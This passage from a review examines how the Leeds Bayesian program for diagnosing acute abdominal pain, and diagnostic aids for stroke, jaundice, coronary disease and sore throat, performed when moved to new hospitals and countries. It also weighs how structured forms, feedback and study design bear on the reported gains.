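Neither a changed prior nor a stricter cut-off can by itself explain such a fall in sensitivity. Requiring a higher probability for a diagnosis of appendicitis leads to more missed cases but fewer false alarms, and in Germany the program did worse than in Leeds on both. Either the findings on the forms must have differed from those of Leeds patients with the same diseases, or the German departments must have used a version of the program with different data.

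The loss is also surprisingly large compared with the loss in Leeds when Leaper and colleagues replaced the program's counted probabilities with clinicians' estimates. With those estimates, the program still found 111 of 121 cases of appendicitis (92%), with a specificity of 95%, according to Liu and colleagues' tables. Rough estimates of the conditional probabilities therefore did little harm to the diagnosis of appendicitis when the patients and examining doctors were from Leeds. In Germany, the findings themselves may have distinguished the diseases less well. The comparison does not prove this, because the errors in the clinicians' estimates may have partly cancelled each other out.

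Kraemer's results include no figures for local doctors, so they cannot show directly whether the German patients were difficult for everyone to diagnose. A later study of 1,484 patients in Germany and Austria, published by Ohmann in 1999, gives a rough idea of how accurate doctors there were. Without a diagnostic aid, they found 174 of 190 cases of appendicitis (92%) and ruled out the disease in 552 of 639 other patients (86%). If Kraemer's patients were similar, doctors would have found most of the cases that the program missed. But Ohmann studied different patients some years later, and the doctors may have used tests that the program did not.

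The program's performance may also have differed between the six departments in ways the pooled figures don't show. A sensitivity of 53% could mean that the program did equally badly everywhere, or that it worked well in some departments and failed almost completely in others. The second pattern would suggest a local cause, such as how the doctors in a department filled in the form.

In *Evaluation of automatic knowledge acquisition techniques in the diagnosis of acute abdominal* (1996), Moustakis, Lang and colleagues said they tried machine-learning techniques on the same problem because existing systems still had high error rates.

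### Three Scottish hospitals with doctors as a yardstick

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared local clinicians with a Bayesian program called CAD-A and an amended version, DIAG, in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals that represented a range of practice. CAD-A was probably related to the Leeds program. Liu and colleagues trace it to a 1976 study by Gunn that appears to have used the Leeds system.

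CAD-A's overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 59% and DIAG's from 56% to 62%, while the clinicians' stayed at 65%. CAD-A's accuracy probably varied because of something that affected the program in particular, such as the local mix of diseases or local habits in recording findings. If one hospital's patients had been harder to diagnose, its doctors should have done worse too, unless they happened to be better doctors. The amended program generally did better, so some of CAD-A's errors came from the program and not from the difficulty of the cases.

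The program and the doctors were almost equally accurate on appendicitis alone. In Liu and colleagues' table, which covers 4,998 of the Scottish patients, the program found 444 of 547 cases of appendicitis and the doctors found 442. The doctors correctly ruled it out in 132 more of the other patients than the program did. (The same table also gives 777 as the number with appendicitis, which does not fit these counts.) Most of the doctors' lead in overall accuracy therefore probably came from telling the other diseases apart. The German and Norwegian results cover only appendicitis, so they would not reveal a weakness of that kind.

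Sutton concluded that computer systems based on Bayes' theorem have no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The trial tested only two versions of one program, which is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The trial does show that doctors would have been wrong more often if they had accepted CAD-A's diagnosis whenever it differed from their own.

### Tests abroad by the Leeds group

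Members of the Leeds group also tested the program abroad. Horrocks published a test on Canadian patients in 1976, and Staniland, who had described the program's original database, published one on Norwegian patients in 1980. Their results help separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of who ran the test.

| Test | Patients | With appendicitis | Program: sensitivity and specificity | Doctors: sensitivity and specificity |
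|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 28% | 99% and 96% | 88% and 86% |
| Canada, 1976 | 104 | 33% | 91% and 99% | No figures |
| Norway, 1980 | 313 | 33% | 81% and 78% | No figures |
| Norway, 1987 | 77 | 23% | 72% and 53% | 78% and 39% |
| Scotland, 1989 | 4,998 | 11% | 81% and 88% | 81% and 90% |
| Germany, 1993 | 1,254 | 17% | 53% and 90% | No figures |

The program did nearly as well in Canada as in Leeds. It found 31 of 34 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in one of 70 other patients. A move to another country therefore did not always ruin its accuracy. But Liu and colleagues class the study as retrospective, so the patients' findings probably came from existing records, and someone had to translate them into the terms of the Leeds form. If the translators knew those terms well, the test avoided one of the main difficulties of a transfer. It is also unclear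 how well Canadian doctors diagnosed the same patients.

In Norway in 1980, the program did considerably worse even though a member of the Leeds group led the work. Appendicitis was only slightly more common than in Leeds, so the prior probability for that disease was about right, yet both sensitivity and specificity fell. Staniland's team then reprogrammed the computer with data from Norwegian patients and reanalysed the cases, and overall accuracy rose.

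This is the most direct evidence in the group that the Leeds probabilities were part of the problem. Both runs used the same patients and recorded findings, so harder cases or poorer examinations cannot explain the improvement. The size of the improvement in diagnosing appendicitis is unknown because the paper did not contain enough data for Liu and colleagues to calculate it. If the new probabilities came from the same patients whom the program then diagnosed, some of the gain would be artificial, because a program nearly always fits the patients who supplied its data better than it fits new ones.

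### Differences besides the hospital

The tests may not all have used the same version of the program. Its first database held 600 patients, and later versions compared each new patient with 6,000. Liu and colleagues cite the 1972 papers for the data behind both Kirkeby's and Kraemer's tests but do not specify which version either investigator used. A larger database gives steadier estimates for rare diseases. If its patients came from many hospitals, it might also fit a new hospital better than the Leeds data did, or it might average out important differences between hospitals.

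The list of diseases could also have caused errors. The original seven categories included no gynaecological disease, although an ectopic pregnancy or an infection of the fallopian tubes can cause acute abdominal pain. The program would have to give a woman with one of these conditions another diagnosis, plausibly appendicitis. Results from a simpler Swedish score, which Fenyö built from 19 items on the Leeds form, suggest that the patient's sex can matter. The score correctly ruled out appendicitis in 94% of the men without it but only 83% of the women without it. A hospital that admitted many women with gynaecological conditions to its surgical wards might therefore see more false diagnoses of appendicitis. This could have contributed to the low specificity in Kirkeby's series, whose sex ratio is not on record, but it would not explain why the program missed half the cases of appendicitis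 in Germany.

The doctors may also have differed in rank from those in Leeds, where registrars supplied the findings. Liu and colleagues give no rank for the doctors in Kirkeby's study. A test of a similar Bayesian program in Sheffield suggests that rank may matter. Junior doctors and medical students recorded the findings for 344 children, and the program used probabilities from a different population. The program identified 92 of 114 cases of appendicitis, and the juniors and students identified 91. Of the other 230 children, the program ruled out appendicitis in 180, and the juniors and students in 179. The Sheffield program therefore did no better than the people who supplied its findings, whereas the Leeds program had clearly been more accurate than its registrars. The examiners' inexperience may be why, though the children, the program and its data also differed from those in Leeds.

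Doctors also need time to learn the form. The Leeds group gave a simplified version of the program to staff who had not used the earlier one. In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) reported that this version became more accurate than unaided clinicians only after a two-month learning period. At the rate of the 1971 trial, the surgical unit in Leeds would have admitted about 55 eligible patients in two months. If doctors in Norway needed as many patients to learn the form and had no practice beforehand, they would still have been learning it while Kirkeby's investigators collected most of their 77 cases.

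The German departments had more time to learn the form, with an average of 209 patients each. If each department had needed 55 patients to learn it, and the program had missed every case of appendicitis among them, about 155 cases would remain. The program would have found 111 of those, or 72%. Even on that extreme assumption, inexperience with the form would explain less than half of the fall from 99% to 53%.

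## British trials of the program in everyday hospital use

The tests in Norway, Germany and Scotland measured how often the program was right, but not whether doctors improved by using it. Adams and colleagues measured both in the largest trial of the Leeds program, which included 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. They wanted to know whether the program would work in different types of hospital, whether doctors who had never used a microcomputer could use it, and whether patients and the National Health Service would benefit. The trial was not independent, because de Dombal was a member of the team and his group in Leeds analysed the data.

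### The eight-centre trial

The trial compared 4,075 patients who came before the computer arrived with 12,662 who came afterwards. At four of the centres, the baseline period lasted about one year and the test period about two years.

Each centre received a desktop computer, usually a Commodore PET or an Apple IIe, with software based on the Leeds program. The software still used Bayes' theorem, but the data now came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

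The main measure was the diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient. This was a junior doctor, either a house surgeon (in four centres) or a senior house officer (in the others). If the doctor wrote down no diagnosis, the team counted it as an error.

| Measure | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
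| First doctor failed to suspect a condition that needed emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Inflamed appendices that burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Negative laparotomies per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance, but the other improvements are too large to be explained by chance. Serious mistakes in treatment, such as delaying a necessary operation for 24 hours, also fell, from 0.9% of patients to 0.2%.

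Some of the gain in the first row came from doctors writing down a diagnosis at all. The share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded none fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients who did get a diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%. If the baseline doctors had left only 2% blank and been right just as often in the extra cases, they would have scored about 52%, so fewer blanks account for roughly a third of the improvement. (The published baseline percentages for right, wrong and missing diagnoses add up to slightly more than 100%, so this estimate is approximate.)

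A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same years, such as better training or new staff. Doctors may also take more care when they know someone is checking their diagnoses. Adams and colleagues recognized this problem and argued that the staggered design used at four of the centres corrected for it. They also reported that patients in the two periods were similar in age, sex and diagnosis.

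Liu and colleagues excluded the trial from their review of benefits to patients because it was not randomized. They also objected that the centres had used different protocols and designs, so they considered it eight separate studies whose results should not have been pooled.

Pooling the results of the eight centres could overstate the improvement, because each hospital's share of the patients changed between baseline and test. The two Leeds centres supplied 31% of the baseline patients but 44% of the test patients, while the share from Whipps Cross Hospital in London fell from 40% to 28%. If the Leeds doctors were more accurate than the London ones, the average would have risen even if nobody had improved. This effect is probably small, because even a 20-point difference between Leeds and London doctors would have added only two or three points to a rise of almost twenty, and the individual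 hospitals showed similar trends.

Some of the centres also published their own results. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain at Middlesbrough General Hospital* (Scarlett, Cooke and colleagues, 1986) reported more accurate diagnosis, fewer negative laparotomies and fewer burst appendices over two years than in a baseline year. Middlesbrough was one of the eight centres and contributed 924 patients to the pooled total, so this report does not add independent evidence.

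### How often the computer was right

The program was run on 5,739 patients whose final diagnosis was known. It rated the correct disease most probable in 3,911 of them (68.2%), compared with 91.8% in the 1971 trial. Doctors had skipped the program for some patients because they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and including those patients brings its accuracy to just over 70%.

Adams and colleagues attributed the difference to their doctors being more junior than the registrars of 1971. They noted that their results were closer to those from Airedale and Bangour, two other hospitals where junior doctors had used the system. They also thought their figures were a more realistic guide to what the health service could expect from routine use.

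Inexperience probably explains some of the loss, but the 1971 trial gives reason to doubt that it explains all of it. House surgeons in that trial were right in 72.2% of the patients for whom they recorded a diagnosis. First doctors in the eight-centre trial, who were of similar rank, were right in about 53% during the baseline period, almost twenty points lower, without any program. The eight-centre patients may have been harder to diagnose, or the doctors may have seen them earlier in their illness. The Leeds house surgeons may also have been unusually good, or taking part in the 1971 trial may already have improved them.

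The mix of diseases had changed. At the three largest centres, where the computer was in the emergency department, 64% of patients in the test period had non-specific pain, compared with 49% in the 1971 trial. Diagnosing non-specific pain in every patient at these centres would have been right 64% of the time. The program was 43 points more accurate than this rule in 1971. If the 5,739 patients in the later trial had a similar mix of diseases to those at the three centres, the program was only about four points more accurate than the rule. This suggests that the program's performance fell by more than the drop in accuracy from 91.8% to 68.2% implies.

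The program had also lost most of its lead over doctors. In 1971, it was almost fifteen points more accurate than the registrars whose findings it used. In the eight-centre trial, it was 68.2% accurate, only three points above the first doctors in the test period and six points below the surgical teams after investigation. These percentages cover different groups of patients, and the first doctors had sometimes seen the computer's answer, so the comparisons are only rough.

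The 24-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much accuracy the program lost by moving, because one of the two Leeds centres was the General Infirmary, where de Dombal's group had built it. The published score combines the Leeds patients with the others. If the Leeds hospitals supplied 44% of the computer's cases and the program still scored 91.8% there, its average elsewhere would have been only about 50%. If it scored 68% everywhere, the move might not have reduced its accuracy.

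A score near 70% even in Leeds would fit the earlier result from the Infirmary's emergency department, where the program was right in 69.9% of patients with surgical disorders. That result covers a narrower group of patients and an older version of the data, but it suggests that a new department and less experienced doctors affect accuracy at least as much as a new city does.

### Forms, computer and feedback

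It is not obvious why the doctors improved so much if the program was right in only two-thirds of cases. The computer came with structured forms and, for some doctors, regular feedback on how their diagnoses had turned out. To measure what each part contributed, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the centres into four groups. One group used only the forms, one used the forms and the computer, one used the forms and received feedback, and one had all three.

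Accuracy at these centres rose from 45.7% in the baseline period to 56.7% with forms alone and 64.8% with forms and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Taken at face value, the forms added 11 points, the computer another 8 and feedback at least 3. A statistical analysis found that the forms and the computer made significant contributions of about equal size.

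The 8 points credited to the computer are uncertain because it is unclear whether the team assigned doctors to groups at random. The doctors with computers may have been better or keener to begin with. The most useful comparison would be between the doctors who had forms and feedback and those who also had the computer. If the two groups of doctors were similar, the difference would be due to the computer, but the written results do not give a separate accuracy for the group with only forms and feedback.

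Sutton took a much harsher view in his 1989 review. He wrote that computer-aided diagnosis of the acute abdomen had seemed very promising fifteen years earlier, but that few hospitals now used it. In his judgement, the computer lacked common sense and was less accurate than clinicians. He accepted that patients did better after hospitals introduced the system, but he attributed much of the benefit to the structured collection of data and some to feedback from audit. He advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer. Later that year, he published the results of his test at three Scottish hospitals, where the local doctors were more accurate than either version of the program.

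The developers had partly answered this criticism before he made it. In 1986, Adams and colleagues wrote that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with all of the improvement. They described the computer as one part of a package that encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. They thought the argument about its exact role was important but speculative, and that the improvement among doctors who used the system was beyond dispute.

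The two sides agreed more than Sutton's tone suggests, since both thought that forms and feedback helped. They disagreed over whether the computer added enough to be worth having. The developers' best evidence for the computer was the difference between 56.7% and 64.8%.

In the 1975 Leeds study of staff new to the system, Wilson and colleagues found that doctors' accuracy without the computer's help rose from 73% to 84% in the first five months. When the team withdrew the computer's feedback, accuracy fell back towards its earlier level. The longer series at the Infirmary in Leeds had followed the same pattern.

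Such a reversal again counts against general progress in surgery as the explanation, and it suggests that the doctors had not permanently learned to diagnose better. It does not show whether the computer's advice mattered, because a computer that diagnoses every patient also lets doctors check their own diagnoses, and it is unclear whether these doctors kept using the forms after the computer's feedback stopped.

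The 1977 study in the Infirmary's emergency department is more informative on this point because doctors examined each patient with a structured sheet and made a diagnosis before the computer made its own. Wilson and colleagues reported that the doctors' accuracy in surgical disorders rose from 40% before the study to 61%. The computer's answer came too late to influence those diagnoses, so the 21-point gain must have come from the structured sheet, the regular feedback, or something else that changed at the time. The feedback included the computer's results, so the program may still have helped the doctors learn. The effects were smaller in other areas, such as gynaecology. Wilson and colleagues recommended an educational service aided by a small computer, which is close to Sutton's position.

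Liu and colleagues noted that the 1977 study seemed to include data from the 1975 one, so it is safer to treat the two studies as one body of evidence than as separate confirmations.

### The Whipps Cross patients, reported twice

Only one study, from Whipps Cross, appeared to solve these problems. In *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992) analysed 5,193 patients from one hospital to find out how forms and computers produce their benefits. Liu and colleagues classed it as a randomized trial in which 40 doctors worked with no tool, with forms, with forms and the computer, or with forms, the computer and monthly feedback meetings. It was the only study they accepted as evidence of the program's effect on patients.

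Judging by the counts, these are probably the same patients whom Adams and colleagues reported from Whipps Cross in 1986. That trial had 5,194 patients there, one more than the later study. In the 1986 trial's baseline period, the hospital admitted 689 of 1,611 patients (42.8%). In the later study, doctors with no tool admitted 689 of 1,610. In the 1986 trial's test period, the hospital admitted 1,332 of 3,583 patients, the same totals as the later study's three groups with tools combined. Wellwood and Spiegelhalter were also on the 1986 team.

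| Group at Whipps Cross | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Appendicitis cases identified by first doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,610 | 689 (42.8%) | 29 of 102 (28%) |
| Forms | 1,598 | 610 (38.2%) | 39 of 92 (42%) |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 380 (38.5%) | 35 of 73 (48%) |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 999 | 342 (34.2%) | 26 of 57 (46%) |

So many figures match that coincidence is unlikely. The 1992 results therefore do not independently confirm those of 1986, and any count of the evidence should include the Whipps Cross patients only once.

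The match also undermines the comparison with the "no tool" group. If its patients came from the baseline period, their doctors saw them before the hospital had the system and could not have been randomly assigned alongside the other doctors. All four groups of doctors in the 1986 design used forms, which supports this reading. In that case, the fall in admissions from 42.8% to between 34% and 39% is another before-and-after result, with the same weaknesses as the rest. Liu and colleagues treated it as randomized evidence, although Wellwood was a co-author of their review.

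The three groups with tools all date from the test period, so comparisons between them are fairer. If Liu and colleagues are right about the randomization, it applies to these comparisons. Admissions were almost the same with the forms alone (38.2%) as with the forms and the computer (38.5%). With the computer, first doctors identified a slightly larger share of appendicitis cases, but the groups had only 92 and 73 such cases, too few to tell a real difference of this size from chance. Admissions were about four percentage points lower in the group that also had feedback. That difference would be barely significant even if each patient were counted as independent, and only 20 doctors saw the patients in these two groups.

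This is weak support for Sutton's view, because doctors in the computer groups used the computer in only 50% of eligible cases and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%. If the output helped only when a doctor saw it before making a diagnosis, the comparison would show less than half of its effect. But a hospital that buys the system may find that its doctors use it just as little, so the small difference may be a fair estimate of the benefit in practice.

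Wellwood and colleagues concluded that the main benefit was that junior doctors diagnosed non-specific pain early and accurately. The admission figures from the 1986 trial fit this well, because doctors at Whipps Cross became better at choosing whom to admit. The hospital admitted 18.9% of patients with non-specific pain, down from 28.8%, and 78% of patients with other diagnoses, up from 72%.

The same thing happened on a larger scale at the Infirmary, where admissions for non-specific pain fell from 75% to 35%, while admissions for everything else fell by only about three percentage points. Sending patients with harmless pain home spares them a night in hospital and the risk of a needless operation, and doctors can do this without diagnosing appendicitis any more accurately.

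### The program against the doctors at Whipps Cross

Liu and colleagues also used the Whipps Cross data to compare the program with doctors. They reported a sensitivity for appendicitis of 63.1% for the program and 79.2% for unaided doctors. The program seems considerably worse than the people it was supposed to help, but that depends on which doctors they mean.

The comparison covers 1,985 patients, 130 of whom had appendicitis. These are the combined totals of the two groups whose doctors had the computer, so "unaided" is a doubtful description. The first doctors in those groups identified 61 of the 130 cases, or 47%. The 79.2% figure must therefore describe a later diagnosis, probably one the surgical team reached after more tests or a senior opinion.

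| Who made the diagnosis | Appendicitis identified, of 130 | False alarms, of 1,855 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctors | 61 (47%) | 64 |
| Program | 82 (63%) | 98 |
| Doctors in Liu and colleagues' comparison | 103 (79%) | 149 |

The program identified more cases of appendicitis than the first doctor but also raised more false alarms. The other doctors in the comparison identified more cases than the program and raised more false alarms. None of the three was clearly best overall. A program that finds 21 more cases but raises 34 more false alarms could be useful to a junior doctor deciding at night whom to admit, but would be less useful to a surgical team that has already investigated the patient.

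The program's 63% sensitivity at Whipps Cross was still far below the 99% it had achieved in the 1971 trial. Whipps Cross is in London, so its patients and doctors were new to the program, and this result is better evidence of how the program performs after a transfer than the pooled 68.2%. The result is less certain, however, because doctors used the computer in only half of the eligible cases, yet the comparison includes a program diagnosis for all 1,985 patients. Somebody may have run the program on the remaining patients later. If the analysis instead counted missing outputs as "not appendicitis", then 63% understates the program's sensitivity in the cases where doctors used it.

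### Use after the trials

Junior doctors usually change posts after a few months, so a hospital that wants lasting benefits has to train each new group. The longest record of a hospital trying to do this comes from Airedale. *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital* (McAdam, Brock and colleagues, 1990) describes 5,512 cases there. The diagnostic accuracy of junior staff rose by 10 to 15% in 1974 to 1976 compared with 1973, when the hospital monitored its doctors without the system.

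This gain is smaller than the twenty points in the eight-centre trial, and it comes from the same kind of before-and-after comparison. De Dombal was again one of the investigators. But the program was developed elsewhere, and Airedale would probably not have kept a desktop system for 12 years if its surgeons had thought it worthless. McAdam and colleagues were enthusiastic about the system and other hospitals may not have been, so their experience suggests what is possible but may not be typical.

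Seven district health authorities in north-west England tried the system in 1987. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two were still using it for routine care after 12 months, despite good reports from elsewhere.

The users in the 1986 trial had been much more positive. The team polled 100 of them after the trial, and 76 replied. Most said they had learned the forms in two or three days and the computer in about a week, and 94% thought the system, with some changes, should be more widely available. But 30% complained that it took too much time when they were busy. The 24 who did not reply may have liked it less.

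Time pressure also affected how the hospitals ran the program. Doctors were supposed to consult the computer in 7,757 cases. They did so themselves in 3,451, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 2,298. An ordinary hospital without an assistant might therefore see much lower use. Several centres also valued the assistant for following up patients and telling doctors the results. Sutton thought this kind of feedback was more useful than the computer.

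Adams and colleagues put the cost per centre at £2,500 for hardware and £500 a year for upkeep. Centres that had an assistant spent an average of £3,000 a year on the post. Even with an assistant at all eight centres for two years, the total would have been about £76,000. The team estimated direct savings of £210,000 over the same period from fewer operations, shorter stays and fewer tests. They also calculated a saving of £748,000 using the full average cost of a hospital bed, but acknowledged that a freed bed may stand empty.

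Those savings came from the whole package, and a hospital could use the forms without the computer. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would probably be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool. That ratio depends heavily on their assumptions, particularly about how much the computer adds. A hospital might reasonably pay for the computer if it adds 8 points of accuracy, as the 1986 trial suggested, but the forms are the better purchase if it adds as little as the admission figures at Whipps Cross suggest.

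*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared structured forms, computer advice at the bedside, and computer-based teaching for inexperienced doctors, at Whipps Cross and at a rural hospital. Teaching packages are attractive for a program that has moved to a new hospital, because a doctor who has learned from one does not need the program's probabilities to fit the next patient.

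## Transfer tests of aids for stroke, jaundice and other diseases

Acute abdominal pain may be an unusually hard problem for a program moved to a new hospital, because the diagnosis depends on signs that doctors judge by hand, and non-specific pain, the largest category, is loosely defined. If programs for other diseases kept their accuracy in new hospitals, the problem would more likely lie in diagnosing abdominal pain than in moving programs. Investigators have tested aids for stroke, jaundice, coronary disease, sore throat and infections at new sites, with mixed results.

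### Stroke

The best evidence that a program can work well in a new place comes from a 1983 study by Zagoria and Reggia on identifying the causes of strokes. They had already raised the issue in a 1981 conference paper with two colleagues, *Bayesian classification in medicine*. For the 1983 study, they took probabilities from a large database of stroke patients in a distant place, put them into a Bayesian program, and ran it on the records of 100 local patients.

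Zagoria and Reggia compared the program with physicians, and with Bayesian classification that used more easily obtained probabilities, either local or subjective. The program, which used data from a distant site, did surprisingly well against these alternatives. They concluded that for some medical problems such systems may be significantly more transferable than most people believed.

These comparisons suit a hospital that has no large database and must choose between borrowing one and doing without. They agree with the Leeds experiment, in which using clinicians' estimates lowered the abdominal pain program's accuracy by nine points. But they do not measure how much accuracy was lost by using data from another hospital, because a program can lose a good deal and still beat one that uses guesses. Measuring the loss would require the program's score on new patients at the hospital that supplied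 the data.

The sample of 100 patients was also small. If the program had been right in 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from 71% to 87%. Because the study was retrospective, no doctors had to learn a new form while treating patients.

The correct diagnosis is also harder to establish for stroke. A surgeon can often see an inflamed appendix, but doctors usually have to infer the cause of a stroke by interpreting tests. In *Modeling the diagnosis of stroke at two hospitals*, Melski, Caplan and colleagues (1989) studied 651 patients at Beth Israel and Massachusetts General, both in Boston. The two hospitals diagnosed the five main categories of stroke in clearly different proportions. To find out why, the team built a Bayesian model of how each hospital made its diagnoses and used it to rediagnose the other hospital's patients.

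When two hospitals diagnose a kind of stroke at different rates, a model built at one can be run on the other's patients to test why. If its count of that kind of stroke matches the count by the patients' own doctors, the difference probably comes from the patients. If the counts differ, it probably comes from how the doctors diagnose. By this test, the differences in lacunes (small strokes deep in the brain) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) came from the patients. The differences in embolism (a clot that travels to the brain from elsewhere) and atherothrombosis (a clot that forms on a diseased artery) came from the diagnostic process.

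A program that moved between these hospitals could therefore have scored badly on embolism even if the patients had been identical, because the receiving doctors would have diagnosed some of the same strokes differently. The two services also took arteriograms (X-rays of the arteries) at markedly different rates, but their patients' morbidity and mortality did not differ, so those outcomes give no reason to prefer one hospital's diagnoses to the other's.

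The method has a weakness if each model kept its own hospital's prior probabilities. When a patient's findings are inconclusive, such a model tends to give diagnoses that are common at that hospital, which would look like a difference in diagnostic practice. The effect would be largest for embolism and atherothrombosis, which are hard to tell apart.

*StrokeClassifier* describes a much later program that classified the causes of strokes from electronic health records and had a similar weakness. Its performance was less than 5% lower on outside records than on its home records, and it was right in about 70% of 405 outside cases. But when it diagnosed large-artery disease, which roughly corresponds to atherothrombosis, it was right only 37% of the time. It may have been weak at this on its home records too. The program also had far more information than a bedside aid would have, because it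 worked from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay.

### Jaundice

Jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes, can come from liver disease, which physicians treat, or from a blocked bile duct, which may need surgery. Investigators took a program built from data on 319 patients at London hospitals and tested it on 144 consecutive patients at two hospitals in Stockholm. They entered up to 82 items about each patient, including symptoms, physical signs and laboratory results. The program assigned only 49% of the patients to the correct diagnostic group out of twelve, with a confidence interval of about 41% to 57%.

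The program did much better on some parts of the problem. It recognized every case of acute viral hepatitis and was 87% accurate in separating medical from surgical jaundice. Most of its trouble was with blocked ducts, where it was poor at telling malignant from benign obstruction and one malignant cause from another. It would have been far more useful for deciding whether to call a surgeon than for identifying the exact disease.

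The investigators also compared the Swedish patients with the London ones. Viral hepatitis and two chronic liver diseases were more common in London. Stockholm had more alcoholic cirrhosis and Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition. The prior probabilities were therefore wrong. The conditional probabilities were also wrong, because nausea, vomiting, loss of appetite, weight loss, itching, pale stools and dark urine were still more common in London after the investigators adjusted for the different mix of diseases.

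None of the abdominal pain tests separates the two kinds of change as directly. The Stockholm patients probably had less weight loss and itching because they entered hospital about two weeks sooner after their first symptom. The investigators considered differences in admission policy an important cause. Doctors in the two cities may also have asked about symptoms differently, but that would not explain why the Stockholm patients were six years older on average.

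It is unclear how much of the 51% error rate came from the move, since some of these diseases may have been difficult to separate in London too. The investigators replaced the London numbers with numbers from the 144 Stockholm patients. When they reclassified the same patients, the program was well calibrated and 97% accurate. They found this encouraging enough to justify prospective studies, but said that Swedish hospitals could not use the London version directly.

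The 97% is a poor guide to what local data would achieve with new patients. The 144 patients fell into 12 groups, an average of 12 per group, and the rarer diseases must have had fewer. If a disease has only three patients, its 82 frequencies come close to describing those three people. By a rough calculation, even if all 82 findings were coin tosses unrelated to any disease, a program that multiplied their probabilities would still correctly classify most of the patients who supplied its numbers. The true benefit of local data is therefore smaller than the 48-point gap, possibly much smaller.

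In 1987, Lindberg and colleagues published a test of another jaundice aid, a set of Danish diagnostic scores, on patients outside Denmark. *Transferability modelling in the TREAT decision support system*, by Zalounina, Andreassen and colleagues, cites it as an example of a system that did poorly after transfer. But the paper also lists Zagoria and Reggia's stroke study, which reached the opposite conclusion, so its list is too unreliable a basis for counting the Danish scores as a second failure.

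### Coronary disease

Coronary disease is a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can confirm it with an angiogram, an X-ray of those arteries, so the final diagnosis depends much less on local habit than a diagnosis of the cause of a stroke does. Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989), in *International application of a new probability algorithm*, tested a formula built from 303 patients who had angiograms at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The formula was a discriminant function, a weighted sum of clinical findings and non-invasive test results, with weights that allow for overlap between findings.

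The researchers applied the formula to patients who had angiograms in Hungary, California and Switzerland. They also ran CADENZA, a Bayesian program whose probabilities came from published medical studies, on the same patients. The table shows the average predictions, calculated by adding each reported average error to the actual share of patients with disease.

| Receiving site | Patients | Actually had disease | Average prediction, Cleveland formula | Average prediction, CADENZA |
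|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | 48% | 54% |
| Long Beach, California | 200 | 75% | 80% | 86% |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 84% | 77% | 86% |

The formula's calibration worsened, but not severely. Its predictions reflected the large difference between Budapest and the other two groups, and its average error was never more than ten points. However, an average can hide larger errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A formula that is 20 points too high for half the patients and 20 points too low for the rest has an average error of zero.

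A wrong prior probably doesn't account for all three errors. If it did, overprediction where 75% of patients had disease and underprediction where 84% did would mean that the share in Cleveland was between those figures. With a prior that high, the error in Budapest should have been much bigger than ten points. The meaning of the findings had therefore probably changed too, unless the five-point error in Long Beach, which comes from only 200 patients, was mostly due to chance.

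Surprisingly, the aid that used numbers from a single hospital did better than CADENZA, which used numbers from the wider medical literature. CADENZA overpredicted more in Budapest and Long Beach, although it was closer in Switzerland. Its sources may explain the overprediction, since published studies often describe patients with unusually clear disease. Its method may also have contributed, but the two aids differed in both sources and method, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

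Detrano and colleagues found that the Cleveland formula classified modestly more patients correctly than the other aid in Hungary, and a similar number elsewhere. They concluded that such formulas give reliable and useful probabilities for patients with chest pain where the disease is neither rare nor nearly universal. The Swiss group is near the upper end of that range, since five out of six patients had the disease.

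A more recent coronary model, described in *Calibration*, did worse, although its developers had drawn on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Of those patients, 31% had obstructive coronary disease, compared with 44% of the 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, on whom investigators then tested the model. The model overestimated the risk in Innsbruck, with predicted odds about 2.8 times too high overall. The difference in prevalence does not explain this error, because a prior based on the original centres' lower rate should have made the model underestimate the risk.

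The predictions were also too extreme, so the overestimation was greatest for patients with high predictions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.69, so the model did not rank patients especially well either. Entering the local frequency of the disease could not alone have fixed the model, because its weights were wrong too. Re-estimating the weights from the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

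### Sore throat

Rules for sore throat are much simpler. Most sore throats come from viruses, and doctors want to know which patients have group A streptococcus, a bacterium that antibiotics can kill. A throat culture can show this but takes time. *The diagnosis of strep throat in adults in the emergency room* (1981) gave a rule that estimates the probability of strep from four findings: pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender glands at the front of the neck, a history of fever, and no cough. The probabilities came from adults at one urban emergency room.

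| Findings present | Probability of a positive culture |
|---|---|
| 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 0 | 2.5% |

Two of the four findings come from the patient's story and two from the examination. The study also modelled the guesses of a resident, a doctor in training, and found that the resident relied too much on the examination and too little on the story. Doctors at a new hospital could therefore have the right findings and still benefit from the rule.

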